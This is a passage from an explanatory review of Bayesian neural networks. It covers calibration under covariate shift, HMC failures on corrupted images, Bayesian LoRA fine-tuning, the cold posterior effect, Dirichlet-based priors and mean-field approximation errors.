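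The conventionally Bayesian methods did less well than the ensemble. Variational inference was by far the best method on shifted MNIST digits, but no better than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10. Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet or on text, and warned that the ranking of methods on MNIST did not carry over to other data. Restricting the uncertainty to the last layer barely helped, although Kristiadi and colleagues had found a last-layer method enough to reduce confidence on scaled-up noise, which is much further from the training data than blurred or noisy photographs are.

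ECE also overstated dropout's performance on ImageNet. Dropout's median ECE was less than half the ordinary network's, but its median Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. The ensemble had the best score, 0.667.

The results differed on the advertising data, where the task was to predict clicks from 37 million examples. Ovadia and colleagues simulated change by replacing some of the categories, such as product codes, with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensemble's ECE was 10.0%, no better than the ordinary network's, though its Brier score was again the best. Dropout had the lowest ECE, at 8.5%.

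Even the best method can be far too confident. Networks trained to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from genetic sequences were also given sequences from 60 kinds they had not been trained on. An ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

### Gains at equal cost

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much compute to train and run as a single network, so it ought to do better. To check whether size alone explained the gain, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, but neither accuracy nor calibration improved under medium or strong corruption. They also found that an ensemble of five gave most of the benefit.

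Dropout needs only one training run, but each prediction requires one pass through the network per sample. In their image experiments, Ovadia and colleagues used 128 passes per prediction for dropout and ten for the ensemble, and the ensemble was still better calibrated on the most heavily corrupted images. They found diminishing returns beyond five dropout samples. A user who predicts often and trains rarely therefore has little reason to choose dropout, unless storing several networks is a problem. Temperature scaling needs no extra passes and is the obvious choice when the data won't change.

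The strongest evidence for Bayesian inference at similar compute comes from sampling methods. In the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, an SGLD chain took 10,000 passes through the training data, less than half as many as the ensemble of 50, and was more accurate on both ordinary and corrupted images. But it was not better calibrated, and its predictions on ordinary images were even less confident than HMC's, which were already underconfident. Each prediction also required averaging 900 networks.

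Other samplers have not consistently beaten ensembles. *Non-convex Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) compared several on CIFAR-100. A plain ensemble of ResNets with 20 or 32 layers outperformed a cyclical version of stochastic-gradient HMC and SWAG, which builds an approximate posterior from the weights that ordinary training visits. The paper's own sampler had the best accuracy and log-likelihood, but only matched the plain ensemble on the Brier score.

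### Why exact averaging can fail on corrupted images

HMC lost more accuracy on corrupted images than any other method in the table, and ended up level with a single ordinary network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced this to weights that the training data leave undetermined. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights attached to them keep their prior distribution, like $c$ in the earlier example with logit $4x_1+c\,x_2$. If $w'$ stands for all the other weights and the prior treats $c$ as independent of them, then

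$$p(c,w'\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p(\mathcal D\mid w')\,p(w')\,p(c)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(c\mid\mathcal D)=p(c)$$

Every sampled network therefore has a random value of $c$. In a point estimate, weight decay drives $c$ to zero, where the prior density is highest, because the likelihood doesn't depend on $c$. If noise lights up the corner pixels at test time, they don't affect the point estimate's output, but each sampled network multiplies them by a random number.

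In the earlier example, random values of $c$ did no harm to the averaged answer, because positive and negative ones cancelled. A ReLU prevents this cancellation. Consider a network with one hidden unit and the logit

$$4\max(0,\;x_1+c\,x_2)-1$$

where $x_1$ is 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 0, and $x_2$ is a pixel that is always zero in training. On clean inputs, the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.95 when $x_1=1$ and 0.27 when $x_1=0$, so it gets both right. Let the prior on $c$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and treat the other weights as known.

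Now noise raises $x_2$ to 3 on an input of class 0. In the half of the sampled networks where $c$ is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and the probability of class 1 stays at 0.27. In the other half, the hidden unit switches on and usually pushes the probability close to 1. The average is 0.59, so the Bayesian model wrongly assigns the input to class 1. For an input of class 1, the same noise lowers the average from 0.95 to 0.69, so the two classes become hard to tell apart. The point estimate has $c=0$, so it still gives 0.27 and 0.95.

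The averaged network makes wrong predictions with low confidence, which lowers its accuracy more than it harms its calibration. This may explain why the first HMC study found mixed results for ECE on corrupted images even though accuracy and log-likelihood were poor.

Izmailov and colleagues proved that the result for pixels that never change holds more generally, for any weighted sum of the inputs that stays constant throughout the training set. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for example, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, and the difference keeps its prior distribution. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over the image, the result holds if such a sum is constant across all the patches that the filter sees.

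An experiment on MNIST tested this by adding noise only along directions in which the training images hardly vary. The averaged network lost accuracy, while the point estimate barely changed. When the noise was along the directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. The theory also predicts that corruptions do the most damage when they break the constant relations between pixels, as noise does. Rotating or shifting a digit mostly preserves these relations, and consistent with the theory, the Bayesian networks were most competitive on rotated, scaled and shifted digits.

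The losses in accuracy could be very large. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer ResNet sampled by HMC had an accuracy of 44%, against 69% for the point estimate, although HMC was more than five points ahead on clean images. On MNIST digits with added brightness or fog, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian ones were nearly 20 points less accurate than the point estimate.

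Here a good setting of the weights exists, since the point estimate is one, but the posterior doesn't narrow enough. This differs from the usual problem with a wrong model, where no setting fits well and the posterior concentrates on a bad one. The calibration guarantee would hold under covariate shift if the prior were right, but this prior makes a black corner pixel as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit. If that were true, the averaged network's uncertainty would be justified.

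The result may also explain why ensembles did well in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. Each member of an ensemble trained with weight decay is an approximate point estimate of the same kind, so it too has small weights where the data do not determine them. Dropout and SWAG also stay close to such an estimate. The first HMC study concluded that good results for approximate methods on corrupted data may be a sign of a poor approximation. If so, the fact that ensembles remain calibrated on corrupted images is not evidence for exact Bayesian averaging.

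### A prior that follows the data

Izmailov and colleagues proposed to repair the prior. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs, after subtracting their mean. The EmpCov prior, short for empirical covariance, gives the first-layer weights the distribution

$$p(w^1)=\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance of the weights is $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$. Where the inputs never vary, only $\epsilon$ remains, and the sampled weights stay close to zero. In the example with one hidden unit, $\epsilon=0.0001$ gives $c$ a standard deviation of 0.01. Raising $x_2$ to 3 then moves the average for class 0 only from 0.27 to 0.28.

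Izmailov and colleagues argue that the prior is legitimate because it depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. In their experiments, the prior improved a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 under almost every corruption, with the largest gains on noise and on images from a different source. It made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles.

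The prior did not solve the problem completely. A convolutional network on MNIST improved little until the sum of the weights in each filter was also constrained. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the averaged network remained worse than a point estimate. HMC also requires so much computation that the tests were limited to small networks. The prior covers only the first layer, but units deeper in a network can also stay at zero throughout training and leave the weights after them undetermined.

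### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

Nobody can run HMC on a model with billions of weights, and doing so might bring little benefit. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that pretraining uses so much data that the benefit of Bayesian inference is unclear. Fine-tuning is a better target because it uses smaller datasets and often produces overconfident models.

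Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the problem manageable. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and $A$ and $B$ have rank 8, then $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Bayesian methods then need a posterior over only $A$ and $B$, or part of them.

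The 2023 paper applies the Laplace approximation to an adapter after ordinary training. BLoB, a variational method from 2024, learns a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$ during training. ScalaBL (2025) learns only one mean and one variance for each of the eight ranks. Training-Free Bayesianization, also from 2025, adds noise to a trained adapter and searches for the most noise that keeps the adapter's performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance. Like temperature scaling, it tunes a single number after training.

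Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared these methods with ordinary LoRA, temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles of ten adapters. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, including versions that read images. Their figures for ordinary LoRA show how uneven the problem of overconfidence is:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Test loss before | Test loss after |
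|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice questions | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Winogrande, common sense | 51.1% | 76.0% | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| SLAKE, questions on medical scans | 78.9% | 89.2% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| SRQA, matching formulas to plots | 67.3% | 96.6% | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| MathVerse, mathematics with diagrams | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.75 | 4.76 |

Winogrande questions have two possible answers, so always giving each a probability of 0.5 would produce a loss of 0.69. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 25 points, but the loss was still 2.61. If nearly all of that loss came from wrong answers, each contributed about 11, so on those questions the model typically gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 50,000. On MathVerse, the model became more certain but learned almost nothing else. On the formula task, where it learned to answer nearly every question correctly, the loss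 fell to nearly zero.

On OpenBookQA, a question set used in earlier papers, temperature scaling was about as good as BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization at every model size. Accuracy hardly differed between methods, because it depends mostly on what the model had already learned. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier would do better to collect held-out data and fit a temperature.

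On the smallest versions of Winogrande, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than ordinary LoRA, but the scores of all the methods converged as the training set grew. This is consistent with the gain coming from uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as data accumulate. Exact inference might not have the same advantage, since small datasets also leave more directions in weight space undetermined, and Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC could do worse than a point estimate when data were scarce. The adapter methods search a much smaller space, centred on a trained solution.

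Most of these methods run the whole model ten times per prediction, once for each sampled adapter. The Laplace method avoids this, but its memory use grew so quickly with model size that Samplawski and colleagues considered it a serious obstacle. A typical training run takes only 5 to 20 minutes.

To test whether the gains hold when the data change, they added increasing noise to the medical scans. Accuracy fell for every method. At the strongest noise, ordinary LoRA remained confident in its wrong answers, while the Bayesian methods became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive with the Bayesian methods, which differs from Ovadia and colleagues' results on badly corrupted photographs. However, this experiment covers only one dataset and one kind of corruption.

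Bayesian methods helped most clearly in choosing which examples to label. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples of the formula task and let each method repeatedly pick ten more. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a lower test loss than the point estimates, with ScalaBL among the best. The sampling methods picked examples on which the sampled networks disagreed, whereas the point estimates could use only the total entropy of their predictions.

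Several methods published in 2026 aim to reduce the computation or improve the approximation. In *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, Xiang, Li and Lu (2026) restrict the posterior to the last layer, so that a prediction doesn't need repeated passes through the whole model. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) randomly switch off ranks of the adapter and report excellent calibration without a loss of accuracy.

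The most striking results come from *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which reports reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in test loss on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA. These are best cases, and a large percentage reduction is easier to achieve when the baseline is very overconfident.

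## Whether uninformative priors have spoiled the test

Most of the Bayesian networks described so far used an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero for each weight. Researchers choose this prior because it is easy to work with, not because it expresses what they believe about the weights. Bayes' rule guarantees calibrated predictions only if the prior is right, so an experiment that uses a prior nobody believes tests the prior as much as the rule. People who defend Bayesian averaging on these grounds have to show both that the usual prior is bad and that a better one would change the results.

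### From weights to functions

Each setting of the weights defines a function from inputs to probabilities, so a prior over weights is also a prior over functions. One can see which functions the prior makes likely by drawing weights from it, before any training, and looking at the network's predictions.

A prior that is vague about weights can still strongly favour particular kinds of function. For example, if a linear classifier has two classes and 10,000 input features, each about 1 in size, and the prior gives every weight a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the logit has a standard deviation of $100\sigma$. With $\sigma=1$, which looks noncommittal, 96% of the classifiers drawn from the prior are more than 99% confident about any given input. With $\sigma=0.001$, 95% of them give a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. A $\sigma$ of about 0.018 spreads the probabilities roughly evenly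 between 0 and 1. (These figures and those in the next example come from direct calculation.)

Depth adds a problem that rescaling can't fix. Let $c$ be the correlation between the logits that randomly drawn networks give to two inputs. In a very wide ReLU network without bias terms, each extra hidden layer changes it to

$$c_{\text{new}}=\frac1\pi\Bigl(\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)\Bigr)$$

For two unrelated images, $c$ starts at 0, rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer and reaches 0.87 after ten. With two classes, a random ten-layer network gives both images the same label 84% of the time, compared with 50% for a linear classifier. The formula does not depend on the variance of the weights, so a wider or narrower prior changes how confident the predictions are but not how similar they are for the two images.

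Something similar happens in real networks, although they have features that this calculation leaves out. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew weights for a 20-layer ResNet from a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and ran the CIFAR-10 training images through each random network. A typical network gave most of its probability to the same few classes, whatever the image. Averaged over 100 networks, the probabilities were close to even across the ten classes, because different networks favoured different classes.

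The even average makes the prior look more neutral than it is. Suppose a mint makes only two-headed and two-tailed coins, in equal numbers. The first toss of one of its coins has a 0.5 probability of heads, but anyone who knows how the coins are made can predict every later toss after seeing the first. A prior that was vague about functions would produce networks that sort images into classes in many different ways. A strange prior doesn't necessarily ruin the posterior, though, because 50,000 labelled images rule out any network that gives them all the same label.

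### The cold posterior effect

The main evidence that something is wrong with the posterior comes from the same paper. Wenzel and colleagues raised the posterior density to a power:

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;\bigl[p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

With $T=1$ this is Bayes' rule. With $T$ below 1 the posterior is cold, meaning sharper than the one Bayes' rule gives. This posterior temperature is different from the softmax temperature used in temperature scaling. Setting $T=0.1$ is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten.

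In the earlier example of a mint, three heads in a row gave a forecast of 0.8 for the next toss. Cooling to $T=0.1$ makes the three heads count as thirty and raises the forecast to 0.97. As $T$ approaches zero, the forecast approaches 1, the maximum likelihood estimate. A neural network's posterior shrinks onto its peaks as $T$ approaches zero, and Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) point out in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* that it then approaches a deep ensemble.

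In the main experiment, Wenzel and colleagues trained the ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a stochastic-gradient sampler. At each temperature, they ran the sampler for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. An ordinarily trained network of the same design had an accuracy of 92.22%. The Bayesian average did worse than this single network at $T=1$. Its accuracy and test cross-entropy both improved markedly once $T$ fell below 0.1, and it still beat the single network at $T=0.0001$. Lowering $T$ also reduced ECE.

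Wenzel and colleagues estimated that even with unlimited samples, the test cross-entropy at $T=1$ would level off at 0.341, still worse than at lower temperatures, so too few samples did not explain the result. On the IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

If the model and the inference were right, no change to the posterior should improve predictions on average. The experiment therefore looked like evidence against the Bayes posterior itself, and Wenzel and colleagues questioned the value of approximating it more accurately if it predicts poorly. They also found that many earlier successes of Bayesian deep learning relied on cold posteriors, in at least one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published work in which a Bayesian deep network performed well at $T=1$.

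To check the sampler, they generated data from small networks drawn from the prior, so the prior was correct by construction. Both their sampler and HMC then predicted best at $T=1$. They therefore doubted that the sampler was the cause, which left the prior and the likelihood as possible causes.

### Data augmentation

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped and shifted the training images. Izmailov and colleagues repeated the experiment without this augmentation in their HMC study, and according to Marek and colleagues, the cold posterior effect then disappeared entirely.

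A counting error can explain why augmentation matters. Suppose each image $x$ has $K$ altered versions $x_1,\dots,x_K$, and the sampler sees one of them at random in each pass. On average, the image then contributes the following factor to the likelihood:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid x_k,w)^{1/K}$$

All $K$ versions of an image together count as one observation. If they carry as much information as $K$ separate images, this count understates the evidence, and raising the likelihood to the power $K$ in the posterior would correct it. Marek and colleagues credit Kapoor and others (2022) with showing that this undercounting makes the network fit its training data too loosely and that cooling compensates for it.

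Augmentation can't be the only cause. Marek and colleagues cite Nabarro and others (2022), who built augmentation into the model in a principled way and still found the effect. Wenzel and colleagues also found it in their network for film reviews, which they trained without augmentation or any other technique that distorts the likelihood. They found it again in a modified ResNet without such techniques, though they called that experiment slightly inconclusive.

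The effect also appears in models trained without stochastic gradients. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, used a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network with two hidden layers. They conditioned it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with a gradient-free sampler. Temperatures below 1 improved both accuracy and likelihood.

### Clean labels and curated datasets

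Adlam and colleagues argue that the usual priors overstate aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the labels. If one person labels a CIFAR-10 photograph "cat", a second person will almost certainly label it "cat" too. But suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only options and every probability of "cat" is equally likely beforehand. Then the first label raises the probability that the second one is "cat" only to two thirds. Under such a prior, a clear label is only weak evidence, and a cold posterior corrects for this by giving each label more weight.

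For one Gaussian process classifier, they calculated that two labels of the same input would differ 2% of the time at $T=1$ and about 0.4% of the time at $T=0.01$. They also tested the argument on a regression problem with known noise. When the model's noise standard deviation was set to the correct value of 0.1, the best temperature was 1. A cold posterior did better when the standard deviation was set to 1, and a warm one did better when it was set to 0.01. In this kind of regression, though not in classification, cooling is exactly equivalent to staying at $T=1$ and multiplying both the model's noise variance and the prior variance of the function by $T$.

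Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, traces the clean labels to the way people build datasets. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that they all choose label $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x,w)^S$$

which is the likelihood at a temperature of $1/S$. This model also answers a technical complaint about cold posteriors, that their class probabilities do not add up to one. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and $T=0.5$, they become 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to 0.52. In the labelling model, the missing 0.48 is the probability that two labellers disagree and discard the image.

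Aitchison tested the theory on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 labels each. Cooling changed the test error and the test log-likelihood by a factor of about three on a dataset of the galaxies on which the labellers agreed most, but by only about 20% on a dataset of galaxies chosen at random. When Aitchison added wrong labels to CIFAR-10, the effect disappeared and eventually reversed.

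In another experiment, Aitchison trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labeled by about 50 people. Cooling gave almost no benefit when training used all the labels, but a large benefit when it used one label per image. However, using 50 labels multiplies the evidence from each image by about 50, much as a temperature of 0.02 would. Aitchison acknowledges this and replies that a Bayesian should use all the data. The result therefore fits the theory but doesn't show that curation caused the original effect.

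A more serious objection, noted by Marek and colleagues, is that Izmailov and colleagues found no cold posterior effect when they sampled a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with HMC, although the labels were just as clean. The HMC average was still underconfident on CIFAR-10, as one would expect from a model that overstates label noise. Clean labels may therefore matter for calibration even when cooling doesn't help overall.

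The effect also occurs in reinforcement learning, without curation by human labellers. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian networks that learned to play MinAtar, a set of simplified video games, by estimating the value of each move. Across five temperatures, with 50 runs at each, colder posteriors were associated with better play. The data came from the games, so no labellers had filtered out ambiguous cases.

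### Changing the prior over weights

Wenzel and colleagues tested the prior by trying Gaussians with a wide range of variances, and the best temperature was well below 1 for all of them. This fits the calculation above, in which the variance affects only the scale of the logits. They also found that the best temperature was lower for deeper and wider fully connected networks. Depth makes random functions more alike, but the calculation does not explain why width should matter.

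Marek and colleagues showed that the prior's variance gives little control over the trained model's confidence. Wider priors made randomly drawn ResNets more confident, as in the linear example. But after training with data augmentation at $T=1$, the networks had low confidence on the training images whatever the variance. With a cold posterior, the trained model could reach 99% confidence even when networks drawn from the prior had confidence near 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes.

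Another test is to vary the amount of data, because each new example adds a factor to the likelihood while the prior enters only once. If the prior is at fault, the effect should grow as the dataset shrinks. Marek and colleagues report that Noci and others (2021) found that it does. Wenzel and colleagues had compared the Bayesian average with a point estimate trained on the same prior and likelihood, with mixed results. With little data, the Bayesian average held up better than the point estimate on CIFAR-10 but deteriorated faster on film reviews.

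Fortuin and others (2021) looked for a better prior by examining the weights of ordinarily trained networks. According to Marek and colleagues, they found that priors with heavy tails or with correlations between weights could improve Bayesian networks. A heavy-tailed prior keeps most weights small but allows a few to be large. But Bayesian networks trained on CIFAR-10 with augmentation fitted the training data too loosely under a wide range of popular priors.

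The HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues also counts against the idea that the Gaussian shape is the main problem. Predictive performance varied little with the scale of the prior, and was similar for Gaussian priors, mixtures of Gaussians and heavier-tailed logistic priors. These results show that the shape of each weight's distribution matters little. However, the priors all treat the weights as independent, so the results are weaker evidence about priors that constrain functions directly or link the weights to the data. The covariate-shift prior from the previous section, which links the weights to the data, substantially improved accuracy on corrupted images.

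A point estimate can show the same problem without any averaging. Aitchison trained a ResNet without batch normalisation to find the peak of the posterior, and found that giving the likelihood more weight relative to the prior greatly improved its predictions. In ordinary training, this amounts to reducing the weight decay, which practitioners routinely set below the value a sensible Gaussian prior implies. At least part of the cold posterior effect may therefore come from a poor balance between prior and likelihood, which ordinary training corrects by tuning the weight decay.

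### Underfitting

Undercounting images, overstating label noise and using too strong a prior all stop the posterior from concentrating on networks that fit the training data well. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, proves that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits. Experiments by Marek and colleagues agree with this. Without cooling, their ResNet classified only 88% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, and across the models they tried, higher training accuracy almost always went with higher test accuracy.

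This result predicts that cooling will not help a posterior that already fits well, but it does not show whether underfitting comes from augmentation, the labels or the prior.

Zhang also argues that tempered posteriors are legitimate Bayesian posteriors, each corresponding to a different combination of prior and likelihood. On this view, tuning $T$ is a way to choose a better model. But that doesn't mean anyone would have believed the corresponding combination before seeing the results. Adlam and colleagues compare tuning the temperature in regression to empirical Bayes, which means using the data to help choose a prior. That may be good practice, but success with a tuned posterior is weaker evidence for Bayes' rule than success with a prior chosen in advance.

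Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, doubt that temperature merely corrects a wrong model. They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house-number images, and a smaller network on Fashion MNIST. They fitted a Laplace approximation around each trained network, drew 100 samples from it and varied the temperature. The coldest posterior, which is practically the original point estimate, nearly always had the best accuracy. The best temperature for test cross-entropy could be below, at or above 1, depending on the dataset.

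ECE improved at some temperatures, but accuracy generally fell when it did, except on Fashion MNIST. Temperature scaling does not lower accuracy. Pitas and Arbel also found that the accuracy at a fixed temperature depended on which trained network they started from, even though the data and the likelihood were the same. They conclude that the temperature can't only be correcting a mistaken estimate of label noise.

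Their own explanation is that Bayes' rule does not guarantee good accuracy on new data when the model may be wrong. Theorems that do bound the test error of an average over networks often include an adjustable temperature. The experiments are limited, however, because a Laplace approximation describes only the area around one trained network and misses the very different solutions that an ensemble or a long HMC run can find.

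### Replacing a cold posterior with a confident prior

If cooling works because the labels are clean, it should be possible to put that belief into the prior and keep Bayes' rule. A Dirichlet prior is a natural choice, because it is a distribution over the class probabilities themselves:

$$p(\hat y)\;\propto\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\hat y_k^{\,\alpha-1}$$

Here $\hat y_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. With $\alpha=1$ all predictions are equally likely, and with $\alpha$ below 1 the prior favours predictions close to 0 or 1. In the example with two people and two labels, $\alpha=1$ gives a probability of two thirds that the second label matches the first, while $\alpha=0.01$ gives 0.99.

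This density fails when used directly as a prior over weights. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a sampler can keep raising it by making the weights larger. Kapoor and others avoided the problem with an approximation that matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. Marek and colleagues showed that the approximation also changes the likelihood. When they tested the two changes separately, neither the new prior alone nor the new likelihood alone matched the cold posterior.

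Their own solution, the DirClip prior, stops the density from growing once a log-probability falls below some value $v$, such as −10:

$$\log p(\hat y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha-1)\max(\log\hat y_k,\,v)+\text{constant}$$

They applied this to the predictions on every training image and combined it with a Gaussian prior over the weights. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, and with the posterior temperature kept at 1, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%. Changing the prior alone can therefore bring accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to that of a cold posterior.

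The prior was much less successful at producing good probabilities. The Dirichlet density gives more weight to very small probabilities than to high confidence. For three classes and $\alpha=0.01$, Marek and colleagues calculated a density of 3.6 for a confident prediction of 99%, 0.5% and 0.5%, but 1,102 for an almost even split between two classes with 0.00002% for the third.

The trained networks had the corresponding fault. Individual DirClip samples misclassified almost 10% of the test images and gave the true label of each a probability below $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Samples from the cold posterior never did this. Averaging the samples' predictions reduces the damage, because one network that gives the true label a reasonable probability is enough to prevent an extreme loss. But DirClip needed about 200 samples to reach a test likelihood that the cold posterior reached with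 about 20.

Sampling was also difficult. It worked from a random starting point only when $\alpha$ was above 0.8. Below that, accuracy fell to 10%, because the prior increases the probability of whichever class the network already predicts, even if that class is wrong. Marek and colleagues therefore had to start from a network that already classified every training image correctly. They also designed a prior that directly rewards high confidence and closely approximates a cold posterior at low temperatures, but could not sample from it because it has too many local peaks. They still recommend cold posteriors in practice.

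### Other attempts at better priors

DirClip is one of several function-space priors, which start from the predictions a network should make. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe two others. Tran and others (2022) tune a prior over weights until the functions drawn from it resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process, whose properties are easier to interpret. Nalisnick and others (2021) penalise a network when its predictions differ greatly from those of a simpler model.

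Such priors are specified over functions and must be converted into priors over weights, which is hard because many settings of the weights give the same function. An exact conversion would have to account for how much of the weight space each prediction occupies. Marek and colleagues did not attempt this, so the predictions of networks drawn from their prior do not follow the Dirichlet distribution they started with. The prior is valid, but even they do not know exactly which functions it favours.

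Pretraining can supply a far more informative prior than independent Gaussians around zero. A pretrained network already computes useful functions, and a prior concentrated around its weights favours similar ones. Bayesian fine-tuning of language models uses a simple form of this prior. Even with it, the Bayesian adapters that Samplawski and colleagues tested had no clear advantage in calibration over temperature scaling.

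Arnstad and colleagues keep the prior on the weights but give it more structure. In their Dirichlet scale mixture prior, the weight from input $k$ to unit $j$ has the distribution

$$w_{jk}\sim\mathcal N\bigl(0,\;\tau^2\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}\bigr),\qquad \sum_{k}\xi_{jk}=1$$

where $\tau$ sets the scale for a whole layer, $\lambda_j$ sets it for one unit, and $\xi_{jk}$ is the share of that unit's variance that goes to input $k$. The shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. With ten inputs and a very large $\alpha$, each share is close to 0.1. With $\alpha=1$, the largest share averages 0.29, and with a smaller $\alpha$, one or two inputs usually receive most of the variance. Because the shares must add up to one, a larger share for one input leaves less for the others.

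A heavy-tailed distribution for $\lambda_j$ can shrink some units almost to nothing while leaving others large. Arnstad and colleagues report that the resulting networks predict competitively with far fewer effective parameters and make it easier to remove many of the weights. The advantages were clearest on moderately small datasets with correlated inputs. They also cite evidence that such heavy-tailed priors can reduce the cold posterior effect.

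### Better priors and adversarial attacks

Arnstad and colleagues also report that their priors give robustness to adversarial attacks, which is plausible. In the earlier linear classifier, using 100 inputs instead of 10,000, with the same sum of squared weights, cut the attack's effect on the logit to a tenth. A prior could therefore make a network harder to fool by concentrating its weights on a few inputs, whether the network uses a single set of weights or an average over many.

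To credit the prior with robustness on ordinary image classifiers, researchers would need to attack the averaged prediction with a correctly implemented multi-step attack, on a dataset at least as demanding as CIFAR-10, and compare the result with an equally sparse point estimate, since the benefit might come from sparsity alone. No one seems to have done this yet for this prior or any of the others described here. Most work on better priors has measured accuracy, likelihood and the cold posterior effect. Feng and colleagues did try different priors in their attacks, but found no marked Bayesian advantage.

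A better prior is also less likely to cure fragility than to cure underconfidence or sensitivity to corrupted images. The data don't determine what a network does with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, so the prior does. But the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found do predict the label, so with enough data the likelihood outweighs any prior that only makes large weights on them improbable. In the example with two measurements, a prior could make the classifier more robust with unlimited data only by capping the weight on the fragile measurement, which would lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

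## Whether crude approximate inference has spoiled the test

A good prior helps little if the method computes something other than the posterior. Most of the Bayesian networks tested relied on approximations, so a defender of Bayesian averaging can blame the approximation for a bad result. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) require that an approximate method's family of distributions contain one whose predictions resemble those of the exact posterior, and that the method find it.

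### Independent weights

Variational inference finds the member $q$ of its family that is closest to the posterior by maximising the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\Vert\,p(w)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior. The common mean-field version gives each weight an independent Gaussian, so it ignores correlations between weights.

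A regression with two weights shows the cost. Let the prediction be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, give each weight a prior variance of 1, and suppose all 100 training inputs are (1, 1), with a noise variance of 1. The data determine the sum of the weights but not the difference. Direct calculation gives these variances for the prediction:

| Input | Prior | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | 2 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
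| (1, −1), unlike training | 2 | 2 | 0.020 |

The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent weights whose sum is well known but whose difference is unknown. As a result, it is a hundred times too certain about the unfamiliar input, which is the error textbooks warn about, and it is also too uncertain about the familiar one.

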